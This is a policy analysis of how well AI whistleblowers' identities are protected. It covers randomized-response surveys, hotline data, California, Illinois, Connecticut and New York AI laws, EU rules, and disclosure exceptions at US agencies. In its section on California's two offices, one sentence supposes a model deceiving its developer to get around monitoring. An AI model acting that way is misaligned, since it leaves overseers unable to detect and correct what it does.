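Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested the same idea on survey answers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The company had more than 25,000 workers, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers at two of its plants and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The workers knew that senior managers would see the overall results.

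The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. In the ordinary version, the interviewer just asked the questions. In another, the interviewer first explained that the system would always record a "yes" as "yes" but would sometimes record a "no" as "yes", so that at least one answer in five would be a "yes". A worker who complained could plausibly deny it, because nobody who saw a "yes" beside her name could know whether she had said it.

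The researchers could still estimate how many people had really complained, because they knew how often the system altered answers. If a share *t* of workers say "yes" and the system changes 20% of the remaining answers to "yes", the recorded share of "yes" answers is *t* + 0.2(1 − *t*). If 30% of the recorded answers are "yes", then *t* = (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 12.5%.

Workers complained more when they had this cover:

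| Type of harassment | "Yes" in the ordinary survey | Increase with altered answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 1.9 points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled, though from a very low level. The increases are statistically significant but imprecise. Given the standard error, the increase for sexual harassment could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points.

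Boudreau and colleagues tried two other ways of making people feel safe. Some interviewers spent time building rapport, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Neither had a clear effect overall. The second result suggests that collecting less identifying information may not be enough to make people talk through an anonymous channel. But the interviewers called the workers by phone and had their numbers, so leaving out those questions may not have made the workers feel much more anonymous. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

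Nobody checked the answers against independent evidence. The researchers interpret the additional complaints as harassment that workers would otherwise have hidden, which seems likely given how rarely workers in this industry report it. But the method protects false accusers just as well as honest ones. Boudreau and colleagues warn that workers might eventually learn to accuse well-behaved managers, and that managers might respond to the noise by threatening harsher retaliation. A larger trial, which the researchers registered at the end of December 2025, may help to settle this (AEA RCT Registry, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, 2026).

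An authority could ask AI staff a similar question, such as whether their company has published a summary of a safety test that they consider misleading. It could not alter a detailed report in this way, since nobody can randomly generate a convincing set of test results. The method also works badly in a small group. If the system changed each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20%, twelve employees with no complaint would produce 2.4 complaints on average, give or take about 1.4. One real complaint would add only 0.8 on average, which the authority could not distinguish from chance. In a company of 3,000, it would take roughly 55 real complaints to stand out. The method may therefore detect a widespread problem, but not one that only the evaluator's team knows about.

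The Bangladeshi data also show a weakness of escrows. Using the altered answers, the researchers estimated that 40% of teams had at least one victim of sexual harassment, but a victim was often the only person on the team who experienced or reported it. An escrow that waited for a second report from the same team would have left many victims waiting indefinitely. AI safety problems may be different because several people usually see the same test results, though they may not all think there is a problem.

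### What anonymity gains and costs

Many people report only when they can leave out their names. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 55% of reports in 2025 were anonymous. Safecall (2026) puts the share among its own reports at 56%. Both firms sell hotline services to companies, so they have an interest in making anonymous reports look useful, but they seem unlikely to get such a simple count wrong.

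Investigators confirm anonymous reports less often than named ones. NAVEX found that the median organisation substantiated, at least in part, 34% of its anonymous reports and 50% of its named ones. These figures exclude cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports probably end that way more often, because the investigator can't ask the reporter questions, so the real difference in usefulness may be larger.

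Anonymous and named reporters tend to report different things. In NAVEX's data, 43% of complaints about incivility at work were anonymous, compared with 8% of reports about data privacy. Investigators substantiated 48% of all incivility complaints and 74% of all privacy reports, counting both anonymous and named ones. Some of the gap in substantiation rates between anonymous and named reports therefore reflects their subject rather than anonymity itself. Also, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of telephone reports, yet investigators substantiated more of the web reports.

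Gregory Keating, an employment lawyer, argues in an article on Mondaq that companies should worry about the amount of anonymous reporting because anonymous complaints are much harder to investigate. He would keep anonymous reporting, but recommends that companies find ways to write back to anonymous reporters or offer them a meeting with an independent investigator. These statistics don't show whether investigators also take anonymous reports less seriously from the start, because the figures would look much the same if investigators tried equally hard but had less information.

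Even with a lower success rate, anonymous reports are worth having if enough of them would otherwise never be made. Suppose investigators substantiate 34 of 100 anonymous reports. If the organisation required names, and investigators substantiated 50% of the resulting reports, as they do for other named reports, 68 of the 100 people would need to come forward to produce the same 34. If a third or more kept quiet, the organisation would lose substantiated reports. This is a rough calculation from medians, and it treats all substantiated reports as equally important, although a single report about a dangerous model could matter more than hundreds of complaints about rude colleagues.

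The hotline figures are far above the 13% in Beri and Baker's 30 cases. Beri and Baker attribute their low figure to their reliance on famous cases and to stress, which may have stopped people from thinking carefully about protecting themselves. The hotline data support the first explanation. So does AIWI's collection, which has 16 anonymous disclosures from one year and only six named cases, some of them much older. However, neither AIWI's collection nor Beri and Baker's is a random sample.

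Beri and Baker's four anonymous cases include Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who were identified against their will. The source of the Panama Papers is still anonymous. The fourth, Thomas Tamm, gave information to The New York Times and later told its reporters that they did not have to go to jail for him. Two exposures out of four is worrying, but all four people went to journalists or WikiLeaks. None used a lawyer's filing or an official mailbox of the kind the evaluator might choose.

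## What do AI laws and bills promise about the reporter's identity?

California, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to accept anonymous reports from some of their staff. New York left whistleblower protections out of its AI law, but its attorney general takes anonymous reports. The European Union applies its general whistleblower rules to AI. The American laws cover reports inside the company in fair detail but have very few rules about what a public official may do with a reporter's name.

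### California's channel inside the company

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met both conditions, though there are probably more by now.

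A covered employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The transparency rules forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee because her job is to assess such risks, and she could probably report the published summary on either ground. A colleague on contract would have no right to use the channel, because SB 53 covers only employees.

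The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. It can't update an anonymous reporter without a way to write back, so in practice the law requires a two-way mailbox. The law does not specify who should run the mailbox or whether the company may record when people log in.

Login times could matter because the reporter has to come back every month. Suppose the evaluator always reads her updates at work, and the company can see the time of each visit. It checks which of the twelve people were at their desks at that moment, and each visit fits the evaluator 1.5 times as well as it fits each of the others. One visit raises the probability that she is the reporter from 8% to 12%. After six visits, it is:

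1.5⁶ / (1.5⁶ + 11) ≈ 51%

The 1.5 is invented, and the clues would not be fully independent, since people tend to keep the same hours from month to month. But a company could learn a lot from a series of visits that each reveal almost nothing. The evaluator could avoid this by reading her updates at home on her own computer, or the company could hire a contractor that doesn't record login times.

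LawAI criticises SB 53 for requiring a "reasonable" process without explaining what that means. A company could put the reporting channel under its own lawyers, who represent the company, not the reporter, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report. SB 53 also does not require a confidentiality policy for the channel. Such a policy would matter to an employee who gives her name or reveals it by accident.

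### Who reads an internal report

The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. LawAI considers this a strength because the board can see what employees are worried about and whether anyone is addressing it. It also means that more people who may know the evaluator and her work will read her report. SB 53 does not require the company to summarise the report or remove identifying details before sharing it.

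Under the quarterly rule, the company does not have to share the report with an officer or director whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing. But if the evaluator writes only that "the company" published a misleading summary, the officer who approved it will still receive her report. She would be better off naming him, if she knows who it was. The exception also does not cover her manager if he is neither an officer nor a director. SB 53 does not require the company to show him the report, but it does not forbid it.

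As LawAI noted, no clause expressly bars the company from trying to find out who used the channel. SB 53 forbids retaliation, as well as rules and contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting. An employee might persuade a court that a search for the reporter violated one of these prohibitions, for instance if investigators threatened people until somebody confessed. A discreet search of the access logs would be much harder to challenge.

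The company may already have a list of suspects. SB 53 requires it to inform covered employees of their rights, and one way to comply is to send each of them a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. The evaluator then no longer has to guess whether the law covers her, but the company has a record of everyone it considers a covered employee. It could instead post a notice in the workplace, although it would still have to make sure that new and remote covered employees received one.

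If the company identifies the reporter, SB 53 may not protect her from retaliation. She can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she had "reasonable cause" to believe it. LawAI points out that somebody could therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 when the company punishes her. This could happen to the evaluator if she sincerely thinks the summary is misleading but a court finds that she overlooked an obvious reason to discount some of the model's answers.

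### Calling the attorney general's hotline

SB 53 also protects covered employees who report outside the company, to the attorney general or a federal authority. LawAI criticises the lack of any requirement that these external channels be anonymous or confidential. That is largely true of the text of SB 53, but it also lets covered employees use a whistleblower hotline that the attorney general already ran under an older law.

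California's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, from 2004, requires the attorney general to refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review. "During the initial review of a call", the attorney general or that authority must keep confidential what the caller disclosed, including the caller's identity and the employer's name. LawAI describes the hotline but does not mention this duty, so its criticism is too broad. If the evaluator calls the hotline and gives her name, the official who answers cannot lawfully pass it to her manager during that review.

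The duty may not last long, though. The section does not define "initial review", but the review presumably ends by the time somebody opens an investigation. An official can hardly ask the company for the results of the second test run without revealing that someone has called about the company. The evaluator's name therefore loses this protection at about the time her manager first has a reason to look for her. The section then stops requiring confidentiality, though it does not make her name public. She has to rely on other law, such as the privilege that lets California officials withhold an informer's identity in some cases.

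It is also unclear whether the duty continues after the attorney general refers the call. Since the section mentions both the attorney general and the "appropriate government agency", the better reading is probably that the agency must also keep her name confidential during its own initial review. On a stricter reading, there is only one initial review, and it ends when the attorney general decides where to send the call.

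The wording also limits the duty to hotline calls about possible violations of the law or of a company's duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. So the duty may not protect someone who writes a letter or speaks to an official in person. SB 53 lets a covered employee use the same hotline to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but the legislature did not amend the confidentiality clause to cover such calls. A court would probably extend the clause to them, because SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally, but an employee can't be sure of that before calling.

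LawAI's practical concern therefore still applies. California promises confidentiality to anyone who calls the attorney general, but the promise is too short and too uncertain for a lawyer to tell the evaluator that her name will stay secret.

SB 53 protects an employee from retaliation for reporting to a federal authority, but the federal office's own rules determine how it treats her name. The act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress.

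### What the state may do with the report

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, so a company cannot get one by filing a records request. An exemption of this kind lets officials refuse requests but does not forbid them to share the report in other ways. The California Legislature justified the exemption by the risk that a report's contents might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, so it was apparently not designed with reporters in mind. An engineer who is not a covered employee and reports a violation under California's general whistleblower statute would need a different exemption.

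SB 53 allows the attorney general to send covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI companies' own reports of safety incidents, has the same power. Before sending anything, either office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reporter's identity is not on this list, so an official could apparently send a legislative committee a report that names the employee. The official would probably remove the name, but SB 53 does not require it.

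The omission looks more like an oversight than a decision, because another clause does protect the reporter. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about covered employees' reports, leaving out anything that would compromise the "confidentiality of a covered employee". That should keep names out of print, but aggregation hides little when there are few reports. If the attorney general discloses that covered employees made only one report that year, and ten companies are equally likely to be its subject, each company learns there is a 10% chance that one of its staff made it.

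Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, observes that this is the only place where SB 53 mentions confidentiality in connection with covered employees. The act protects companies' information more carefully. The Office of Emergency Services must give developers a confidential way to submit summaries of certain risk assessments, limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and protect the files from unauthorised access. Lawmakers could close much of the gap by applying these rules to employees' reports and adding the reporter's identity to the list of things an official must consider.

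### Two offices in California

California's SB 53 requires a company to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A covered employee who wants to warn the state about a catastrophic risk must go to the attorney general to be sure of the act's protection. LawAI calls this separation "perhaps unusual", but adds that an employee may still report a violation of the law to the Office of Emergency Services, because California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of violations to any government agency.

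The Office of Emergency Services must also give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A report must include the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include the reporter's name, so an employee could presumably file one anonymously. This would not help the evaluator much, because her test results concern possible future harm, and most critical safety incidents involve harm that has already happened. It could be more useful to an employee who saw a model deceive its developer to get around monitoring, since that can count as an incident before anyone is hurt.

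The split can affect who learns the reporter's identity when one office needs information that the other holds. Suppose the evaluator tells the attorney general that her company never disclosed an incident. The attorney general's staff would have to ask the Office of Emergency Services whether the company filed a report. They could request all of the company's incident reports without explaining why, which would keep her name within the attorney general's office. But SB 53 also allows the attorney general to send the Office of Emergency Services her whole report, and more people would then know who she is.

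### Illinois and its wrong section number

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) closely follows California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Some summaries give 2028 because large developers do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an independent auditor until January 1, 2028. The whistleblower section has no such delay, so the anonymous internal channel must exist when the act takes effect.

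Because the dates differ, an employee could report a catastrophic danger or a misleading statement about one during 2027, but she could not report her company for failing to publish the framework, since it would not yet have to.

Illinois's rules for the internal channel are almost the same as California's. A covered employee at a large developer may report anonymously, and the developer must send the employee monthly updates. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except for any officer or director the reporter accuses. Illinois also does not expressly prohibit a company from trying to identify the reporter.

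External reports are simpler in one respect, because the office that receives the evaluator's account could compare it with the company's without telling another office about her. The act protects covered employees who go to either the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency, and companies must send their incident reports to both.

However, the act does not require anyone to keep an external reporter's name confidential. Covered employees can call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, but the act has no equivalent of California's rule on the initial review of a call. It also does not require an annual report like California's on employees' disclosures, so it lacks the only SB 53 clause that protects a covered employee's confidentiality.

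The public-records exemption cites the wrong section. The Illinois General Assembly exempted "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but Section 30 only explains how the act relates to other laws, so nobody can make a report under it. The whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court might well correct such an obvious error, and other exemptions in the state's records law may protect the reporter's name anyway. But the evaluator's company could argue that this exemption does not cover her report. The legislature could fix the error by changing "Section 30" to "Section 20".

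Illinois law authorizes less sharing of reports than California's. It expressly lets officials send reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but that clause doesn't cover employees' reports. The omission isn't a ban on sharing them, but it may protect reporters a little, since an official who wanted to send the evaluator's report elsewhere would have to find authority in another law.

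The act also makes it hard to tell whether the anonymous channels will work. From 2028 an independent auditor must check each large developer every year, but the audit covers the section on safety frameworks and transparency and does not have to include the whistleblower section. An auditor could therefore approve a company whose "anonymous" web form records the name of every employee who opens it. The civil penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation, apply to failures such as not reporting an incident or skipping the audit, but not to failing to provide an anonymous channel.

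### Connecticut's shorter version

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) mostly covers subscriptions, chatbots and other consumer matters, but one section protects staff at frontier developers. That section took effect on October 1, 2026, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by January 1, 2027.

Connecticut's channel is narrower than those in California and Illinois. A covered employee may use it to report activity that poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The section has no transparency rules, so the evaluator could not base her report on a misleading summary alone. She would have to argue that the model, or the company's decision to release it, was dangerous. To do that, she might need to include more of the test results, which only twelve people saw.

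Connecticut requires the company to give the reporter "reasonable" updates, while California and Illinois require monthly ones. This is usually a weaker right, because a company might decide that two updates a year are reasonable. Less frequent updates could also help her slightly, since she would have fewer reasons to log in and leave a trace. Officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, but an officer or director whom she accuses must not receive her report or the company's updates about it. This rule is stronger than California's, which only removes the duty to share, so a Californian company that showed her report to the accused officer anyway would not clearly break the law.

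The Connecticut section does not set up a channel for reporting to the state, so it has no rules on what officials may do with a reporter's name. Unlike Illinois, it penalizes companies that fail to provide an internal channel. The attorney general can sue them and ask the court to order them to comply. The order is probably the more serious threat, because the fine is at most $1,000 per violation.

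### New York's attorney general asks for reports

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents, but it doesn't require the anonymous internal channel that the other three states do. An early version would have banned retaliation against employees, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers removed the whistleblower protections from the final version. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

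On September 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, nevertheless urged people at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices to her office. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, says they can file complaints confidentially and anonymously. Any worker with inside knowledge can report, whether or not they are a "covered employee". In a note on Mondaq, a law firm warns companies to expect complaints from former employees and contractors as well as current staff.

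The office takes these complaints through an online portal it opened in October 2019. Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019) describes its anonymous two-way mailbox. At its launch, the portal required people to use Tor, as AIWI's mailbox does. Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* adds that each person received a unique code to refer to the complaint in later messages.

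The portal probably protects the evaluator better than California's hotline does, because the New York official may never learn her name, whereas the Californian official knows it and must keep it secret for an uncertain period. But this protection comes from the portal's design and no clause in the RAISE Act requires it, so a later attorney general could presumably change the system. If the evaluator gives her name, she has to rely on the office's promise and on New York's general laws.

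It is less clear whether the office wants reports of dangers that break no law. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) quotes the alert's request for information about "dangerous and potentially illegal activity", which suggests the activity should be both. Gurrieri (2026), in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, paraphrases it as covering conduct that is dangerous or potentially unlawful. The office can enforce laws on data security, hacking and fraud, and from January it can enforce the RAISE Act. It might have no power to act on a report of a danger that breaks no law.

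The office may soon have more people who can understand such a report. According to Legal 500, James announced a new AI unit on November 17, 2026, that will lead enforcement of the state's AI laws. The unit was still hiring lawyers at the end of that month.

An evaluator in California might reasonably prefer the New York portal to her own state's hotline, at least if the company's conduct also affects New Yorkers. The federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to officials of any state, on the same conditions. But SB 53's special protection for covered employees lists only the attorney general, presumably California's, and federal authorities. If New York revealed her name, she would probably have to rely on California's general statute, which does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law.

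### The federal bill

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Luskin prefers it to SB 53 because it covers all employees in the sector, former staff and independent contractors, and does not require 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A person would only need to believe in good faith that she was reporting a possible violation or security vulnerability. The bill would also override agreements that force employees to take disputes to private arbitration.

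As introduced, however, the bill has no clause on the reporter's identity. It does not require companies to accept anonymous reports, or require officials and members of Congress who receive a report to keep the reporter's name confidential. It would protect the evaluator mainly after her employer had learned that she reported. It could still make identification a little harder, because it also covers contractors and former employees, which widens the pool of possible reporters.

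The bill's supporters tried to pass it quickly in September 2026, but it has not become law, so employees of AI companies have no federal whistleblower statute written for their industry. They can still use laws for other fields, such as the rules on reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, if those laws cover their concerns.

### The European Union

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The act has no confidentiality rules of its own for whistleblowers. Amendments in 2026 postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems but appear to have left Article 87 and its starting date unchanged. Companies cannot breach the postponed duties until they apply, so there are fewer violations to report until then. The duties most relevant to the evaluator, those of companies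 that develop general-purpose models, already apply.

Before August 2026, an employee who reported a breach of the AI Act could rely on the directive only if the conduct also broke rules in a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. An employee who found that a company had skipped a required model evaluation might have had no such rule to cite.

The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, and each member state to have external ones. In both, only staff authorised to handle reports may learn the reporter's identity, unless she explicitly agrees or an exception for investigations and court proceedings applies. This duty of confidentiality has no equivalent of California's "initial review", so it continues while an authority investigates. Member states must also set penalties for breaching it. None of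 the American AI laws has a rule of this kind.

The directive covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, but it lets each member state decide whether authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection from retaliation as anyone else who reports. An evaluator in one EU country may therefore have a right to an anonymous channel that a colleague in another country lacks.

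She could also report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. It opened an online reporting tool in November 2025 for people who work with or for these developers. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The tool encrypts the report and gives the reporter a secure inbox, where she can read updates and answer the office's questions without giving her name. In this respect it resembles New York's portal.

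The directive protects people from retaliation whether they report to EU bodies or national authorities. However, its confidentiality duty is formally addressed to the member states, so the AI Office's promise of confidentiality seems to depend more on EU data-protection law and the terms of the reporting tool. This makes little difference to someone who stays anonymous, but someone who plans to give their name may want to ask a lawyer which rules apply.

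An evaluator in California could also report to the AI Office, but at greater risk. The federal trade-secret immunity does not appear to cover disclosures to foreign regulators, and European law probably could not stop an American company from dismissing her in California. The tool could hide her name from the office, but if her company identified her from the report's contents, she would have much less protection than a colleague doing the same job in Paris.

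### The laws compared

The table shows the laws and bills as they stood in December 2026. The column on known names covers cases in which an official at an external channel has learned who the reporter is.

| Law or channel | Status | Anonymous reports | Duty to keep a known name confidential | Passing the report to other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and hotline | In force | Large developers must accept them from covered employees and send monthly updates | For hotline calls, during the "initial review" | Allowed; officials must weigh trade secrets and security, but not the reporter's identity |
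| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | None in the act | Express power covers incident reports only |
| Connecticut, 2026 act | In force; internal channel due by January 1, 2027 | Large developers must accept them from covered employees and send "reasonable" updates | None in the AI section | No rule in the AI section |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | No whistleblower provisions | None | No rule for employees' reports |
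| New York attorney general's portal | Open | Accepted from any worker, with two-way messages | The office promises confidentiality | No rule in the RAISE Act |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | No required channel | None in the bill as introduced | No rule in the bill as introduced |
| EU whistleblower directive | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026 | Each member state decides; the AI Office accepts them | Yes, throughout the case, with exceptions | Name goes only to authorised staff unless the reporter agrees or an exception applies |

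## When may an intake body reveal who made a report?

Laws that make an office keep a reporter's name confidential usually include an identity exception, a clause that lets the office reveal the name without her consent in certain circumstances. The American AI laws have almost no such clauses, mainly because they rarely impose the duty in the first place. Lawmakers who want to add one will find little guidance written with AI in mind. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that authorities keep reporters' identities confidential, but they do not propose a rule on when an authority may reveal one. Older rules from other fields offer several models:

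- Inspectors general investigate wrongdoing inside US federal agencies. Under the Inspector General Act, now part of the U.S. Code, an inspector general may name an employee who complained only if this is "unavoidable during the course of the investigation".
- The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community covers the US intelligence agencies. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* contains the same test, but also lets this official give the name to Justice Department officials who decide whether to prosecute.
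- The Office of Special Counsel takes disclosures from federal employees. The U.S. Code lets it reveal a name only when this is necessary because of an "imminent danger to public health or safety" or an imminent crime.
- The SEC may reveal a name to a defendant when a public proceeding requires it. The U.S. Code also lets the SEC share the name with other authorities.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear power plants, has a policy rather than a statute. The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) gives six grounds for revealing a name without consent, including an "overriding safety issue" and an investigation of deliberate or careless violations.
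- Article 16 of the EU's whistleblower directive allows an authority to reveal a name only where EU or national law imposes a "necessary and proportionate obligation" to do so in an investigation or court case.

The evaluator works for a private company, so the rules for inspectors general and the Office of Special Counsel would not protect her. The intelligence inspector general may take complaints from anyone but must protect only the names of intelligence employees. The SEC's rule could cover her if the misleading summary broke securities law, and the EU's rule could cover her if her company breached the AI Act. The other rules matter here because a legislature might copy their wording.

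### Who decides, and on what test?

Revealing the evaluator's name is not "unavoidable" if the investigator could get the same evidence from the other eleven people who saw the test results, even if naming the evaluator would be more convenient. But the inspector general in charge of the investigation also decides whether disclosure is unavoidable, and does not have to give reasons or get anyone's approval. PEER's *Inspector Generals*, a guide from a group that supports public employees, warns that nobody may be able to review the decision.

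The intelligence inspector general does not have to meet even this test before giving a reporter's name to an official responsible for deciding whether to prosecute. The U.S. Code does not specify who must be facing prosecution. Congress presumably had the accused in mind, but the wording would also cover an official considering charges against the reporter, for instance for mishandling classified documents.

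The Office of Special Counsel has a much narrower exception, which applies only when a danger or crime is imminent. The office therefore cannot name a reporter just to help prosecutors prove a past crime. A stalled investigation is not enough either, although that is the main situation in which an inspector general can name one.

The SEC applies different tests for revealing a whistleblower's name to other authorities and to defendants. It can share the name with other authorities when it considers this necessary to carry out securities law and protect investors, which would be easy to argue in almost any securities case. It has less discretion with defendants, whom it can tell only once the law requires it.

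At the NRC, the director of the office handling the report normally has to approve the release of a name, but in cases of suspected wrongdoing the agency's investigators can decide for themselves. The NRC may also reveal the name of someone whose own actions are inconsistent with protecting it, so someone who tells a journalist that she has contacted the agency might lose her protection.

The EU's test gives the authority the least freedom. An investigator may reveal a name only if another law requires it, even if revealing it would be useful. In practice, the test's strictness varies by country, because each member state can write such requirements into its own law.

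### Names and clues

Some of these rules protect only the reporter's "identity", while others also cover information that could identify her. This difference could determine whether the evaluator's company learns that she made the report.

Suppose an official tells the company that a report mentions the second test run, which only four people knew about. Under the rules for inspectors general and the Office of Special Counsel, he could argue that he had not disclosed anyone's identity. The SEC must also withhold information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". An SEC official would therefore have to consider whether mentioning the second run could expose the whistleblower, although he might not know how many people had heard about it or what the company's access logs show. The EU rule goes further and covers even indirect clues to the whistleblower's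 identity.

The Office of Special Counsel regularly sends the contents of reports to the employer. If it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing or danger, the U.S. Code requires it to send the information to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back. The office withholds the reporter's name, but the contents of a report from a small team may identify her anyway. If the office does not find a substantial likelihood, it needs her consent before it can send the agency head anything. She therefore has no say in the stronger cases, where the agency has more reason to look for her.

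The NRC tries not to give clues during inspections. Its inspectors should raise a problem without acknowledging that anyone reported it, and they need a senior official's approval to tell a company that an inspection follows a report. If the agency decides to name a reporter to a company, it normally does so orally, which avoids putting the name in a letter that people could copy.

### Who may receive the name?

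Once disclosure is unavoidable, the Inspector General Act does not limit who may receive a reporter's name or require the recipient to keep it secret. The recipient could in principle be the reporter's own manager.

The SEC's rule covers more of what happens to a whistleblower's name after it is shared than any of the other American statutes. The U.S. Code lists eight kinds of authority that may receive the name, including the Attorney General, state regulators and foreign police. American recipients must keep it confidential on the same terms as the SEC, and foreign recipients must give whatever assurances the SEC considers appropriate.

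This protection has a large gap in criminal cases, because the Attorney General may share the information with a grand jury deciding whether to bring charges, and with potential witnesses and defendants. If prosecutors investigated the evaluator's company for fraud, the potential witnesses would include her manager and most of her colleagues.

Like the Illinois AI act, the SEC statute seems to contain a wrong cross-reference. It lets a defendant learn the whistleblower's name in a public proceeding brought by an authority "described in subparagraph (C)", but the list of authorities is in subparagraph (D). The SEC's own rule, which FindLaw reproduces, avoids the problem by referring to any authority that received the information from the SEC.

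That rule also limits the promise to people who report through the SEC's official whistleblower process. The SEC's *Filing Guidance and Confidentiality* warns people who send ordinary complaints that the agency may share their information with other state, federal and foreign authorities. The evaluator could get weaker protection for the same information if she picked the wrong form.

Even if every recipient has a duty of secrecy, sharing a name adds people who could leak it. Suppose five people at the intake body know the name, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it. The probability of at least one leak is:

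1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

If five people at the intake office know who made a report, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing the name, the probability that at least one of them does is about 5%. If the office shares the name with three other authorities, and five people at each can see it, twenty people know it and the probability rises to 18%. The 1% is invented, but a legal duty to keep the name secret would have to make people at the other authorities much more careful to offset the risk of adding fifteen people.

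### Is the reporter warned?

The EU directive requires the authority to tell the reporter before it reveals her name and to explain its reasons in writing, unless this would jeopardise the investigation or the court case. The warning gives her a chance to hire a lawyer, suggest another witness or look for a new job before her manager finds out.

The NRC also promises written notice, and a telephone call if possible, but the notice may come after it has released the name. If its investigators reveal a name at their own discretion, staff should make a reasonable effort to contact the reporter and explain why. The agency also has a useful rule that staff must tell every reporter about the limits of confidentiality at the start of a case, so that she does not assume it is absolute.

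The Office of Special Counsel's statute, the Inspector General Act and the SEC's confidentiality clause do not require anyone to warn a person before revealing that they made a report, but the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Confidentiality & Anonymity When Filing a Disclosure Claim* says the office would try to contact the person. An intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" for Congress must be told of each official step within three days after it happens, which is too late to object.

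In 1996 the NRC's executive director, James Taylor, sent the commissioners a draft policy, *Commission Policy Statement on Protecting the Identity of Allegers and Confidential Sources* (Taylor, 1996), that would let investigators share even the most protected names with the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies without telling the reporter. The current policy still allows this. Taylor argued that investigators and prosecutors need to know who the reporter is so that they can protect her and avoid exposing her by accident. He also thought that notifying her could reveal the investigators' plans. That is a reasonable argument for delaying notice, but it doesn't explain why she should never be told, since the plans stop being secret once the case is over.

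### What happens after a breach?

Of the six rules, only the EU's comes with penalties for people who break the promise, and the amounts vary by country.

The American clauses provide no remedy of their own for an employee whose identity is revealed. Under the U.S. Code, an employee whose company punishes her for reporting to the SEC can get her job back and twice her lost pay, but the same section does not let her sue the SEC for exposing her. She might have a claim under the Privacy Act, a general law on federal records about individuals, but she would probably have to prove that the agency acted wilfully and that she suffered a financial loss. The NRC's directive requires senior staff to review a breach and prevent another one, which may help the next person who makes a report.

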